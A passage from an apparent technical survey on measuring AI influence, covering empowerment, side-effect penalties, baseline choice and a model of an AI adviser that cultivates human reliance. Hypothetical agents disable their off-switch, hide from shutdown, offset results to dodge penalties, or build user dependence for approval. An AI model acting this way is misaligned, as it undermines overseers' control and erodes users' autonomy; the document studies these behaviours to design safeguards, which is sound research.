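| Chance of attaining the least attainable goal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Individual power, with ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Panel A ranks first under POWER, ties with Panel B when the goal is drawn at random, and ranks last for the least attainable goal. Panel A does well under uniform rewards because an agent that can't get its favourite outcome will often get its second favourite. That doesn't help when only one outcome has any value. Whether someone at Panel A has a lot of influence therefore depends on how well one good outcome can replace another, which the panel's wiring doesn't determine.

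Panel C's value is negative because of the logarithm. The squared capabilities add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which is effectively a quarter of a goal, and log₂ ¼ = −2. Heitzig and Potham normally avoid negative values by requiring every state to belong to at least one possible goal. The agent's present state then always satisfies some goal with capability 1, so the sum can't fall below 1. The four outcomes don't meet this condition because they leave out the starting state. If being at the start also counts as a goal, individual power rises to 1.58 bits on Panel A, 1 bit on Panel B and 0.32 bits on Panel C. The ranking is the same, but Panel C now has a positive score even though its buttons make no difference.

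A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. On a panel where every button gives outcome 1, the agent has a capability of 1 for one goal and 0 for the other three, so its individual power is 0 bits if the four outcomes are the only goals. This is the same score as Panel B, where the agent can shift the odds of every outcome, and 2 bits more than Panel C, where the agent has as little influence as on the fixed panel. POWER gives Panel C and the fixed panel the same score, 0.5. Their individual power differs because a predictable result raises that score, whether or not the agent caused it.

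## Influence as departure from what would have happened anyway

When every button on a panel gives outcome 1, the agent deserves no credit for getting outcome 1. A measure of influence can account for this by comparing what happens with the baseline, which is what would have happened anyway, and counting only the difference.

Social scientists have long thought of power this way. In 1957 Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to act differently from how B would otherwise have acted, and Oberman formalizes the same idea mathematically for AI advisers. The definition easily handles the clock. A watcher has no influence over the hand, since it reaches three whether or not anyone is watching. The difficulty is that someone has to specify what would otherwise have happened.

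Most work on that problem comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes while carrying out a task. Researchers want to penalise these changes. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they use the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs.

### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty $\beta\, d(s_t; s'_t)$ from the agent's task reward. Here $d$ measures how far the current state $s_t$ departs from the baseline state $s'_t$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

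An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But an agent that can't undo its action then pays the maximum penalty whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at everything the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

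where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y. If $\gamma_r = 1$, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\left(0,\;R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\right),$$

where n is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose an agent would still be able to reach all ten states of its environment if it did nothing, but a move cuts off three of them. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty for that move is 0.3. If the move cut off six states, the penalty would be 0.6. Gaining access to new states doesn't reduce the penalty, because the formula counts only losses.

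Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising a drop in empowerment. They point out that an agent that destroys one option and creates another may have as much empowerment as before, so it would incur no penalty for the destruction.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the largest discounted total of the i-th reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is

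$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The method, called attainable utility preservation, divides this penalty by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ to put it on a common scale, then subtracts λ times the result from the agent's task reward.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designers want. In small grid environments, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues explain this by noting that the abilities to achieve different goals are often correlated. For example, spilling paint in a factory hampers every goal that needs a clean floor.

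Unlike relative reachability, the penalty covers gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could greatly increase its future rewards by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep this form of penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, measured relative to a designated cautious action.

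### Three baselines and their failures

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state or others like it, so it is penalized for something the diner did. Agents with the reachability and utility penalties took the sushi off the belt to prevent this.

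An inaction baseline uses the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The diner eats in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

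The stepwise inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is therefore penalized once for each effect and gains nothing by undoing its work. The comparison must also look ahead, because a vase dropped from a tower is still intact one step later. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both do this by predicting what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

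Looking ahead can greatly change the penalty. Suppose an agent's auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on, and it can disable its off-switch now or on the next step. Comparing the Q-values directly gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it now, because an agent that waits can still disable it later. Comparing the futures in which the agent does nothing after this step gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996.

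Turner and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. All the agents below avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, but they differed on three other tests.

| Agent | Leaves its off-switch alone | Avoids offsetting | Avoids interfering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same with an inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
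| The same with a starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| The same, penalising only losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes |

Whether the starting-state agent fails with the off-switch depends on the size of the penalty. It left the switch alone when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty for each test and found that agents with the starting-state baseline behaved well.

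The stepwise baseline has a fault that these tests don't reveal. Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, doing nothing means it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for this outcome when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later, so it has no reason to brake. It might even be penalized for braking.

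In this case we want the agent to offset. Vika therefore suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where its task remains done, so that it would lose reward by breaking the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to resist shutdown.

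### The power of an adviser

These penalties measure the effect of an action. An agent that stands still pays nothing, however much it could do. To measure its influence, we need the largest departure from the baseline that it could bring about. Oberman does this for an AI system that can only give advice, and sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It doesn't depend on a probability distribution over reward functions.
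- It tracks "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes already are.
- It is zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and equals the power of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
- It allows a subtraction that shows how much the person has lost.

POWER fails the first two conditions. Empowerment fails the last, because a loss measured in bits doesn't show how much less a person can get of what they value.

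Oberman then defines the adviser's power as its largest possible shift from the person's default behaviour:

$$\text{Dev}(x,\varepsilon)=\sup_\sigma \text{TV}\left(f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon},\,f_x^{T_0}\right).$$

Here σ is the adviser's rule for choosing messages, and ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The two f's are occupancy measures, one with the adviser and one without. TV stands for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

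We can make the same comparison for the button panels by treating button 1 as the default and counting only the outcomes. On Panel A, pressing button 2 instead moves all the probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, a shift of 1. On Panel B, it moves a probability of 1/3 from outcome 1 to outcome 2. On Panel C, no button changes the probabilities, so the largest shift is 0. An agent with no buttons would also correctly score 0.

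Oberman's own definition counts actions as well as states. By that standard all three panels score 1, because pressing a different button changes the action completely. Counting actions is useful for measuring the influence of an adviser, which can control what a person does without changing the state of the world, but here it would hide the differences between the panels.

Oberman measures the person's power differently, as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

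$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_\pi\min_\sigma V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

The person picks the policy π that gives the highest value of a utility function u, assuming the worst possible messages. Their power is the family of these values, one for each utility function. Oberman links the worst-case assumption to the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does.

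### How reliance grows

In Oberman's model, the next state of the world depends partly on the person and partly on the advice:

$$\Pr(x_{t+1}=x')=\varepsilon_t\,D(x'\mid x_t,m_t)+(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(x'\mid x_t).$$

With probability $1-\varepsilon_t$, the person does what they would have done anyway, which leads to the next state according to $T_0$. With probability $\varepsilon_t$, they follow the message $m_t$, and D gives the result. Reliance changes from round to round:

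$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

The number $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly the message $m_t$ builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Someone who at first checks an assistant's driving directions may stop checking and, a year later, be unable to find the way alone. If every message has η = 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance rises from 0 to 0.1 after one message and 0.185 after two, and eventually levels off at 2/3.

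Oberman proves that as ε rises, the adviser can still bring about everything it could before, while for every utility function, the value the person can guarantee falls or stays the same. The person is therefore no better off on any measure that respects the dominance order on reachable futures.

The proof relies on what Oberman calls the echo assumption, that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do and produce the same results. Suppose ε rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The adviser can send its old messages two-fifths of the time and otherwise recommend what the person was going to do. Its old messages then direct behaviour 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.2 of the time, as before, so greater reliance can't limit the adviser.

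Without the assumption, an adviser can be better off with someone who ignores it, for example when it can only say "do B" but wants the person to do A. Oberman considers the assumption realistic for language models, which can write almost anything.

If each round is worth between 0 and 1, the person loses at most ε/(1 − γ)². This bound can be large even when ε is small. At γ = 0.9, a person who follows the advice 5% of the time could lose up to 5 out of a possible 10.

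### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Whether an adviser has an incentive to build reliance depends on its reward. In Oberman's example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, they would always choose the hard task. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, and a person who relies more on the adviser gives more approval for the same answer.

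The adviser's two main messages both recommend the easy task. One is as helpful as possible. The other earns 0.1 less approval but builds reliance, raising ε from 0 to 0.01 the first time the adviser sends it. That adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade during a session but returns to zero when a new one begins.

At γ = 0.95, these later gains are worth 0.097 in a fifteen-round session and 0.102 in a sixteen-round session. An adviser gives up 0.1 in reward to build reliance, so the optimal adviser builds it in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones.

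The change in the person's situation is tiny at first. In a sixteen-round session, the adviser builds reliance only in the first round, because a second attempt would lose it more than it gained, and ε reaches just 0.01. Without resets, the adviser would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, stopping when ε reached about 0.47. At γ = 0.99, it would stop at about 0.90. The person can guarantee a value of 1 − ε in each round, so their loss grows with the length of the relationship.

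This loss remains even when the adviser is kind. If it always recommends the hard task, the person gets the full value of 1 every round. But at ε = 0.47 they can guarantee only 0.53, because they couldn't resist if the adviser changed its recommendation.

### A limit certified once

Suppose inspectors certify before deployment that ε is below some limit, and afterwards check that no message shifts the person's next step by more than the current ε. Every message passes, even if ε has grown, because the person follows it only with probability ε. A fixed limit on how far each message shifts behaviour doesn't prevent this growth either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

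Oberman proves that no limit certified at the start, without accounting for how long the relationship lasts, can rule out an almost total loss. For any certified level below 1, a patient enough adviser can eventually push the loss past any proposed bound short of total loss. The result does not imply that every deployment causes a large loss.

A cap that keeps ε low throughout the relationship limits how much of the guarantee the person loses, but it may still leave the adviser with a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Regular resets can remove that reason if sessions are short enough, but they don't limit influence over someone who starts each session already trusting the adviser.

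Neither safeguard reverses harm that has already happened. If an adviser tries every round to steer a person into a bad state they can never leave, the person has a 92% probability of being there after 50 rounds, even with ε capped at 0.05. Oberman's index of disempowerment therefore adds the value already lost through steering to the guarantee lost through reliance, and subtracts a credit if the adviser is helping.

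The fifteen-round threshold is an illustration, not an estimate for real assistants. If the reliance-building message were twice as effective, building reliance would already pay in seven-round sessions. The model also simplifies people in several ways:

- It uses one number for reliance, although someone may trust an assistant about driving and not about money.
- Reliance doesn't respond to the quality of the advice.
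- When people don't follow the advice, they ignore it completely. They can't, for instance, infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose their own detour. Oberman leaves open whether the value such a person can guarantee always falls as ε rises.
- The person's goals never change, so the model excludes persuasion that changes what they want.

Total variation is also limited because it gives the same value to a shift in probability towards a minor inconvenience and an equal shift towards a catastrophe.

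### Who sets the default?

The scores on the panels depend on the default.

| Default | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Press a button at random | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Press nothing, and no outcome occurs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the last default, pressing any button makes some outcome occur. The agent does influence whether an outcome occurs, but not which one.

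The first two defaults matter less because the agent can produce them with its own buttons. For any default the agent can produce, the largest shift is between half and all of the largest difference between two of the agent's options. Reporting that largest difference instead, with no default, gives the panels the same scores as the first default. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a similar property to predict the effects of actions. It measures each action against a reference mix of actions, and changing the mix doesn't change the difference between any two actions.

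In other settings the default needs more thought. Lindner and colleagues observe that doing nothing would be disastrous for an agent driving on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the default is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An engineer could make "follow the road" the default instead, but would need to know what the agent is for. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares an assistant's effect on bystanders with that of a reference assistant, which might act at random.

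Someone with a stake in the result may also choose a default that favors them. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging AI agents for the risk each action adds to a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, so the operator can't change them to lower the charge after seeing it.

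Even a fair default can mislead if we compare individual outcomes instead of probabilities. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment, any action may lead to a state very different from the baseline, just as moving around may change the weather weeks later. An agent that can't predict these changes isn't steering them. On Panel C, choosing a different button might have changed the outcome of a particular press without changing the probabilities. Comparing probabilities therefore separates influence from luck better than comparing outcomes does.

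A default can also include a lot of influence. Suppose an AI system has run a town's water supply for years, and the baseline is that it continues. Running the supply then counts as no departure, while handing control back to the town counts as a large one. If the baseline is inaction instead, running the supply is the large departure. The maximum shift the system could cause is large under both baselines, because it could either keep the water running or stop it. This is a good reason to measure influence by what an agent could do rather than by how far its actual behaviour departs from a default.

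The problem returns when influence builds up slowly. In Oberman's example without resets, reliance rises to 0.47 over 64 rounds, but never by more than 0.01 in a round. Someone who updated the baseline every round to match the person's latest habits would see only the small changes and miss the total. Oberman avoids this by always comparing the person with how they would have acted without the adviser at the start. But people lose skills they don't use, and after years of following directions a driver may no longer be able to find the way without them. The original baseline then includes abilities the driver no longer has, while an updated one leaves their loss out of the measured influence.

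## Theorems that link reachable states to empowerment

An agent's influence can be measured in numbers of states, bits of information or average reward. Several theorems convert one of these measures into another, each under its own conditions.

### Counting end states

In a discrete world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues derive this in two steps. Once the agent has chosen its n actions, the end state is no longer uncertain, so the information its actions carry is simply the entropy of the end state. With N possible end states, that entropy is at most log₂ N. The agent reaches this maximum by picking one action sequence for each end state and choosing evenly among them. Therefore

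$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2|\mathcal{R}_n(s)|,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_n(s)$ contains the states the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

Empowerment depends on which states the agent can be in after exactly n steps, whereas a state is L-controllable if the agent can reach it within L steps. For the clock's watcher, all twelve hours are L-controllable when L is at least 11, but the hand's position after five hours is the same whatever the watcher does, so five-step empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the agent can stay in any state it reaches, it can arrive early and wait. The states it can be in after n steps are then the n-controllable states, and empowerment is the logarithm of their number.

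Csaky shows that for an agent with limited sensors, one must count distinct observations. Someone in a lift that can reach eight floors has 3 bits of empowerment if the display shows the floor, and 1 bit if it shows only whether the lift is at ground level.

One can also count whole trajectories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. This distinguishes the traveller's two routes, which have the same empowerment if one counts only the café or only the hotel. The coastal route allows two itineraries (1 bit) and the inland route allows four (2 bits).

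In continuous spaces, the number of reachable states can be infinite. Rounding positions makes the number finite but can create false differences between positions. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line. If its position is rounded to the nearest whole number, it can reach two states from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

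Jung and colleagues' remedy of adding a little noise works better. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper about mobile robots, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation ε. For small ε, capacity is then approximately

$$\max_{p(a)} h(S')-\log_2\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right),$$

where h is differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. A robot that can stop anywhere on a 10-metre track has about 4.6 bits with ε = 0.1 metres and 7.9 bits with ε = 0.01. On a 20-metre track it has one bit more in either case. The noise level changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

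### When one set of futures contains another

When outcomes are noisy, Oberman's ranking compares states by their sets of reachable futures instead of by the number of reachable states. One state's set contains another's exactly when the first state offers at least as much value under every utility function.

One half of this equivalence holds because adding options can't lower the best available value. For the other half, suppose the second state offers a future f that the first does not. The first state's set is a convex polytope, so a flat surface separates it from f. A utility function that increases across that surface toward f gives f a higher value than anything in the first set, so someone with those preferences would be better off in the second state.

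A measure is monotone if it never falls when the set of reachable futures grows. The highest value an agent can achieve under a fixed utility function is monotone, and so is an average of such values over many utility functions. Every monotone measure is at least as high in Panel B as in Panel C, because the agent in Panel B can reach every future that the agent in Panel C can.

*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) proves that this kind of imitation is possible exactly when one set contains the other. It also gives an equivalent condition. Suppose the agent is given a message to send, and a fixed rule translates each outcome back into a message. The condition is that, for every distribution of messages and every such rule, an agent at Panel B can get the right message across at least as often as one at Panel C.

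When neither set contains the other, as with Panels A and B, some monotone measures will always rank them differently. For example, the highest probability of outcome 1 and the highest probability of outcome 3 are both monotone measures, but the first is higher for A and the second is higher for B.

### Empowerment as a radius

Empowerment is monotone if the agent's input is a choice of policy. The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

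$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Ji and colleagues show that closed-loop empowerment is the radius of the set of reachable futures $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ in this sense:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_0)=\min_q\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The centre q is the distribution whose greatest distance from any reachable future is as small as possible. The proof has two parts.

1. Suppose the agent chooses among its policies at random, and let $\bar q$ be the resulting average future. For any q, the average distance of the chosen futures from q equals the information they carry plus $D(\bar q\,\|\,q)$. The information is therefore at most the average distance from q, and so at most the largest. This means that capacity cannot exceed the radius.
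2. Now suppose the agent chooses in the way that carries the most information. No reachable future can be further from $\bar q$ than the capacity, because choosing that future a little more often would carry more information. The radius therefore cannot exceed the capacity.

In an example based on one from Ji and colleagues, a lamp has an "off" button that always works and an "on" button that works half the time. If the agent presses each button equally often, the lamp ends up on a quarter of the time on average. The "off" button's result is 0.42 bits from this average, and the "on" button's result is 0.21 bits from it. The agent can therefore send more information by pressing "off" more often. The optimum is to press "off" three times in five, which puts both results 0.32 bits from the new average. This distance equals the capacity.

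Panel C's set is a single point, so its radius is 0. Panel B's set is centred on the even distribution over four outcomes, and each button's result is 0.21 bits from that centre. Panel A's set has a radius of 1 bit.

Enlarging a set can't reduce its greatest distance from any given centre, so it can't reduce the radius either. Oberman lists empowerment among the monotone measures. This argument confirms that for the closed-loop form but doesn't cover the open-loop form, because a set of reachable futures includes futures the agent can produce only by reacting.

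The panels provide a counterexample for open-loop empowerment. An agent that can press up to ten times at Panel C, and can choose when to stop, can end on a chosen outcome with probability 94%. By sometimes stopping after one press whatever the outcome, it can lower this probability to exactly 50%, with the other three outcomes equally likely. It can therefore imitate any button on Panel B, so its set of final outcomes contains that of an agent who presses once at Panel B. But its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 0.21 bits for the agent at Panel B.

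### From reliable states to bits

Two standard inequalities turn a list of reliably reachable states into a minimum number of bits. Suppose that for each of N states, the agent has a policy that puts it in that state at a given time with probability at least p. If the agent picks one of these states at random as its target, an observer who sees where the agent ends up and guesses that this was the target is right with probability at least p.

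Fano's inequality limits how uncertain this observer can be about the target. Write h(p) for the entropy of a gamble with probabilities p and 1 − p. The observer lacks at most h(p) bits about whether the guess is right and, if it's wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) bits about which other state was the target. Before seeing anything, the observer lacked log₂ N bits. As long as p is at least 1/N, this gives

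$$\mathfrak{E}\;\ge\;\log_2 N-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2(N-1).$$

On Panel B, N is 4 and p is 1/2, so the minimum is 2 − 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits. This equals the panel's empowerment because a miss is equally likely to produce any of the other three outcomes.

L-controllability only bounds the average time to reach a state, so we also need Markov's inequality. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds ten times its average with probability at most 0.1. An agent that needs at most L steps on average to reach a state therefore gets there within 10L steps with probability at least 0.9. If it can stay there, it will still be there at step 10L.

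With 16 such states, the minimum is 4 − 0.47 − 0.39 = 3.14 bits at a horizon of 10L. It is 1.05 bits at 2L and 3.88 bits at 100L. These minimums are for closed-loop empowerment, because the policies that reach the states may need to react along the way.

If the agent can also reset from anywhere, Tarbouriech and colleagues' exponential bound on delays gives a stronger guarantee than Markov's inequality, with 3.84 bits of empowerment at a horizon of 20(L + 1) compared with 3.52 bits at 20L.

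Without the ability to stay, the guarantee fails, as it does for the clock's watcher.

High empowerment, however, doesn't guarantee many L-controllable states. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Each button randomly produces one of a million outcomes, and the two buttons share no outcomes. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because the outcome always reveals which button it pressed. But the agent can only choose which group the outcome comes from, and getting a particular outcome from that group takes a million presses on average.

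Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use Fano's inequality, to turn individual power into a minimum for empowerment.

### A ceiling from best-case probabilities

A maximum for empowerment comes from the highest probability the agent can give each outcome. Proposition 3 of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* states that, for a single choice,

$$\mathfrak{E}\;\le\;\log_2\sum_{s}\max_a \Pr(s\mid a).$$

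The right-hand side is individual power with ζ = 1, when the person is fully rational and each outcome is a separate goal.

The bound has a short proof using the radius. Let Z be the sum on the right, and let q(s) be the highest probability that any action gives outcome s, divided by Z. These values add up to one, so q is a distribution. No action gives an outcome more than Z times its probability under q, so every action's outcome distribution is at most log₂ Z from q. The radius, and therefore the empowerment, is at most log₂ Z.

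On Panel B, the best-case probability of each of the four outcomes is 1/2. These probabilities sum to 2, so the ceiling on empowerment is 1 bit, but the actual value is 0.21 bits. Panel A has the same ceiling and reaches it. Four outcomes that can each be reached with probability 1/2 give the same sum as two that can be reached with certainty, but empowerment also depends on which outcomes occur when an action misses its target.

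The same proof works for an agent that acts several times, if each policy counts as one choice and only the final outcome matters. The table compares the upper bound, in bits, with the lower bound from Fano's inequality.

| | Minimum | Closed-loop empowerment | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, one press | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel B, one press | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Panel C, one press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
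| Panel C, up to ten presses | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.92 |

Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for a measure that adds up empowerment step by step with a discount.

The ceiling can fail in two ways. First, it assumes that the person never makes mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong button on Panel A one time in ten has individual power of log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits at ζ = 1, which is less than the panel's empowerment of 1 bit. Second, when ζ is above 1, the proposition bounds a smaller quantity, the information minus (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. At the recommended ζ = 2, Panel B has 0 bits of individual power but 0.21 bits of ordinary empowerment.

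Information theorists call the right-hand side of the inequality maximal leakage. According to *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023), it measures how much seeing a channel's output can improve someone's chance of guessing a fact about its input. The paper identifies it with Sibson mutual information of infinite order, while order one gives ordinary mutual information. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) notes that Sibson mutual information never decreases as the order increases. This gives a second proof of the ceiling at ζ = 1.

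The gap between the two quantities can be large. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) notes that no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage. An extended version of Panel B shows why. It has 100 buttons and 100 outcomes, and each button produces its own outcome 2% of the time and otherwise one of the other 99 at random. The best-case probabilities still add up to 2, so the ceiling is still 1 bit, but empowerment is only about 0.006 bits.

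### Linear systems and water-filling

For linear systems with normally distributed noise, we can compare empowerment directly with Kalman's rank test. Suppose an agent can push each of two quantities separately. A push of size u changes the first quantity by 2u or the second by 0.1u, and noise with variance 1 is then added to each. The agent's power, which is the sum of the mean squared pushes on the two quantities, can be at most 1.

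The rank test counts two controllable directions. If the agent gives power P₁ to the first and P₂ to the second, its actions carry

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+4P_1)+\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.01P_2)\ \text{bits}.$$

This formula squares the gains of 2 and 0.1, so a weak direction adds very little. Splitting the power evenly gives 0.80 bits, while putting it all into the first direction gives the maximum, ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits.

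The general method for dividing the power is called water-filling, because it works like pouring water into a tank whose floor has a different height for each direction. Each height is the noise variance divided by the squared gain, which here is 0.25 for the first direction and 100 for the second. One unit of power raises the water level to 1.25, which covers only the first part of the floor, so the first direction receives all the power. The second direction receives power only if the total exceeds 99.75.

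The rank test describes the case of almost unlimited power. At a power of 10,000, the agent uses both controllable directions, and doubling the power adds about 1 bit, or half a bit per direction. With little power, the number of controllable directions can be a poor measure of influence.

The cart on a rail is a less extreme example. For such systems, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives a general formula, which simplifies to

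$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{\Sigma}\;\tfrac12\log_2\det\left(I+M\Sigma M^{\top}\right)$$

if the sensor reads the full state with unit noise. Here Σ describes how the agent varies its pushes, within its power limit, and M contains the effect of each push on the final state. For a linear system, M has the same columns as the matrix in Kalman's test.

With two pushes and unit power, the cart's empowerment is 0.93 bits. In the best strategy, both pushes go the same way, and the agent varies only their direction and strength. The agent combines a push with a brake, which mainly changes the cart's position, only when its power exceeds 2.24.

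*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) considers the case where noise also acts on the system as it evolves. For a stable system with a perfect sensor and an open-loop agent of limited power, capacity stays finite however long the agent acts. It depends on the controllability Gramian and on a corresponding matrix that adds up the effects of the noise.

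Most robots have nonlinear dynamics. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate their empowerment, which is to linearize the robot's motion around the path it would follow if it did nothing, add a little noise, and apply water-filling. The result is reliable only for small actions. Chung and colleagues instead linearize around a planned sequence of actions and adjust the plan to raise empowerment. With no other objective, their simulated hopping robot got up after a fall and settled into a crouch, where it had more empowerment than when standing upright.

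### Central states and waiting times

Researchers had long noticed that states with high empowerment tend to be central ones, from which an agent can easily reach many others. Ji and colleagues use the radius theorem to explain this. The policies that achieve the maximum lead to corners of the set of reachable futures, all equally far from its centre. A state has high empowerment if these corners are far apart.

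The theorem concerns distributions over future states, so the most empowered state need not be in the middle of a room. Ji and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid where a key gave access to closed-off areas. An agent that sought empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. In a larger grid divided by a wall, the location of the most empowered states also depended on the horizon. Empowerment was high at the opening in the wall and in the middle of each half at γ = 0.5, but was highest at the opening at γ = 0.95.

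Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as a saving in waiting time. Suppose an agent repeats an attempt until it ends in some state s. The average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of s. Let T(s) be this number if the agent picks a policy at random for each attempt, and T(s | z) the number if it always uses policy z. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 T(s)-\log_2 T(s\mid z)\right],$$

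where the average is over the policies the agent picks and the states they lead to. The proof consists of replacing each probability in the definition of mutual information with one divided by a waiting time.

On Panel B, pressing buttons at random takes four attempts on average to produce any given outcome. Always pressing the same button takes an average of two attempts to produce that button's usual outcome, a gain of 1 bit, but six to produce any other outcome, a loss of 0.58 bits. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gain is 0.21 bits.

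This result counts whole attempts from the starting state, however many steps each takes, so it does not convert bits into L-controllable states. It also averages over outcomes the agent wasn't aiming for. A related version, in which the agent continues from wherever the last attempt ended, extends the idea to continuous spaces.

### Adapting to new rewards

Salge and colleagues put forward the hypothesis that seeking empowerment is useful for a wide range of later goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited form of it. Their agent has a fixed set of policies, learns what the rewards are, and then uses whichever policy has the highest expected reward. The rewards of the N states are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance N. If J is the average reward the agent obtains in this way, then

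$$J\;\ge\;\frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8,$$

where I is the information the agent's policies carry, measured with natural logarithms. Each bit guarantees a reward of about 0.34.

The proof compares the best policy with two alternatives: using one particular policy or picking one at random. The expected rewards of these two alternatives differ more when the policies lead to more distinct futures, and an agent that knows the rewards can choose the better alternative. Standard inequalities show that policies that carry a lot of information must lead to distinct futures.

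For the four outcomes on the panels, the guaranteed and actual values of J are 0.34 and 1.13 on Panel A, 0.07 and 0.69 on Panel B, and 0 and 0 on Panel C. On Panels A and B, the guarantee is well below what the agent achieves, so a higher guarantee doesn't imply a higher reward.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which the agent with more empowerment obtains less reward. The first agent can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment and a reward of 0.80. The second can aim for any of three outcomes but hits its target only 77% of the time, which gives it 0.57 bits of empowerment and a reward of 0.95.

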